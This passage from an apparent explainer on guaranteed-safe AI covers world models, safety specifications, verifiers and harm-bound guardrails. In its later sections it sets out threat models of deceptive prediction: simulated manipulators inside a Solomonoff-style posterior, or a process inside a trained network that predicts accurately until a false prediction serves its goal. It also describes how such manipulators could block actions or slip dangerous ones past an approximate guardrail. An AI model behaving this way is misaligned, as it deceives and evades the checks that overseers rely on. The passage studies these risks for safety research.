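This theorem tolerates much larger errors in the posterior than the 2024 bound does, but it assumes that the errors aren't coordinated. Testing that assumption would require a working system, and the 2026 paper gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the step that separates facts from claims.

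### World model, specification and verifier

The harm bound is an example of a broader programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Such a system needs three components:

- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
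- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a known probability.

In the 2024 guardrail, the world model is the set of weighted theories, the specification is the definition of harm, and the verifier is the rule that compares the bound with a threshold. Wilson's 2005 structural verification did not require a world model because it concerned only the AI's goals.

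The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Goertzel and Pitt made a similar point in 2012 about proofs of Friendliness. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but describes suitable world models as still challenging to construct.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can be incomplete as long as it has enough detail for the specification, and that it can err on the side of caution. For example, suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre a second and can stop within half a second, and nobody in the warehouse can run faster than 8 metres a second. If the robot brakes whenever a person comes within 4.5 metres, it will always stop before they touch. The proof covers every path the person could take, so the model doesn't have to predict which one they will take.

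This reply works well for the robot, provided the sensors detect the person. It is less convincing for an AI that advises millions of people or designs new organisms. A model cautious enough to cover every possibility might rule out every action such an AI could take, and nobody yet knows how to build a less cautious model that is reliable.

Writing the specification may be just as hard. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that defining harm well enough to withstand an AI's efforts to get around the definition would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They answer that only the guardrail uses the definition, so the predictor has no incentive to exploit it. Under the 2025 proposal, the system should also consider every plausible reading of an instruction and reject an action that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible one. This protects against ambiguity but not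 a harm that no reading covers.

Another objection is that nobody can verify a large neural network. One possible reply is to move its knowledge into ordinary code that a computer can check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother as she does. Some of a network's abilities would probably be similarly hard to turn into code. The 2024 guardrail avoids the problem by checking each proposed action instead of the whole network, but it depends on the network that estimates the risk.

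Any such guarantee is also limited by the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is below one in a million according to the model, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong. The overall chance of disaster is then only guaranteed to be below about 1%, and more work on the proof can't lower that bound.

### Hypotheses with agents inside them

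Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that even an exact posterior might be dangerous. Solomonoff's prior includes programs that simulate universes. Intelligent beings could evolve in some of these universes and work out that people elsewhere use this prior to make decisions. If they wanted to influence those decisions, they could make their universe output accurate predictions of our data until an important moment and then false ones.

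A short program can produce a universe with complicated inhabitants, so such a hypothesis need not be too complicated to matter. A hypothesis without manipulators has to specify both the laws of physics and where in our universe the data come from. The manipulators could work out which data are likely to inform important decisions and concentrate on those, so their hypothesis might need fewer bits to pick out the right data.

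Suppose the honest hypothesis needs 500 bits to describe physics and 200 to locate the data, while the manipulative one needs 520 and 170. The manipulative hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, so it starts with 1,024 times the weight. This ratio stays the same as long as both predict correctly. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to calculate the real ones, so the argument shows only that this could happen, not that it is likely.

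Dominance limits the damage only as measured by log loss. If the manipulators assign a probability of 1 in 1,024 to a disaster that is certain to happen, the false prediction adds 10 bits to their log loss and they lose their lead, but only after the disaster has happened. A true hypothesis of 700 bits allows up to 70 such errors, and the manipulators would choose when to make them.

One answer is to penalise computation. Under Filan and colleagues' speed prior, a simulation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps loses about 332 bits of weight. But an honest hypothesis that simulates all of physics receives a similar penalty. Quick approximations would probably outweigh both, and they use too little computation to simulate a civilisation. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that Scientist AI's limited computing should count against any theory that needs calculations unnecessary for explaining the data. BoMAI's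 prior gives less protection because it does not penalise computation between episodes.

A smaller version of the problem could survive these penalties. A trained network might contain a process that pursues a goal and predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve that goal. The 2026 paper treats this as one of the rare patterns of coordinated error that its theorem covers. But the theorem measures danger using the exact posterior, so it gives no protection if that posterior itself favours manipulators.

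The cautious guardrail of 2024 has a better defence. It uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory in a set of plausible ones. As long as the true theory is in that set, a manipulative theory can block a safe action but can't get a dangerous one approved. The manipulators could still exert some influence by blocking every action except the ones they prefer. They could do more if the posterior is approximate, because a search might find the manipulative theories and miss the true one. The set may then contain no estimate of harm high enough to block a dangerous action.
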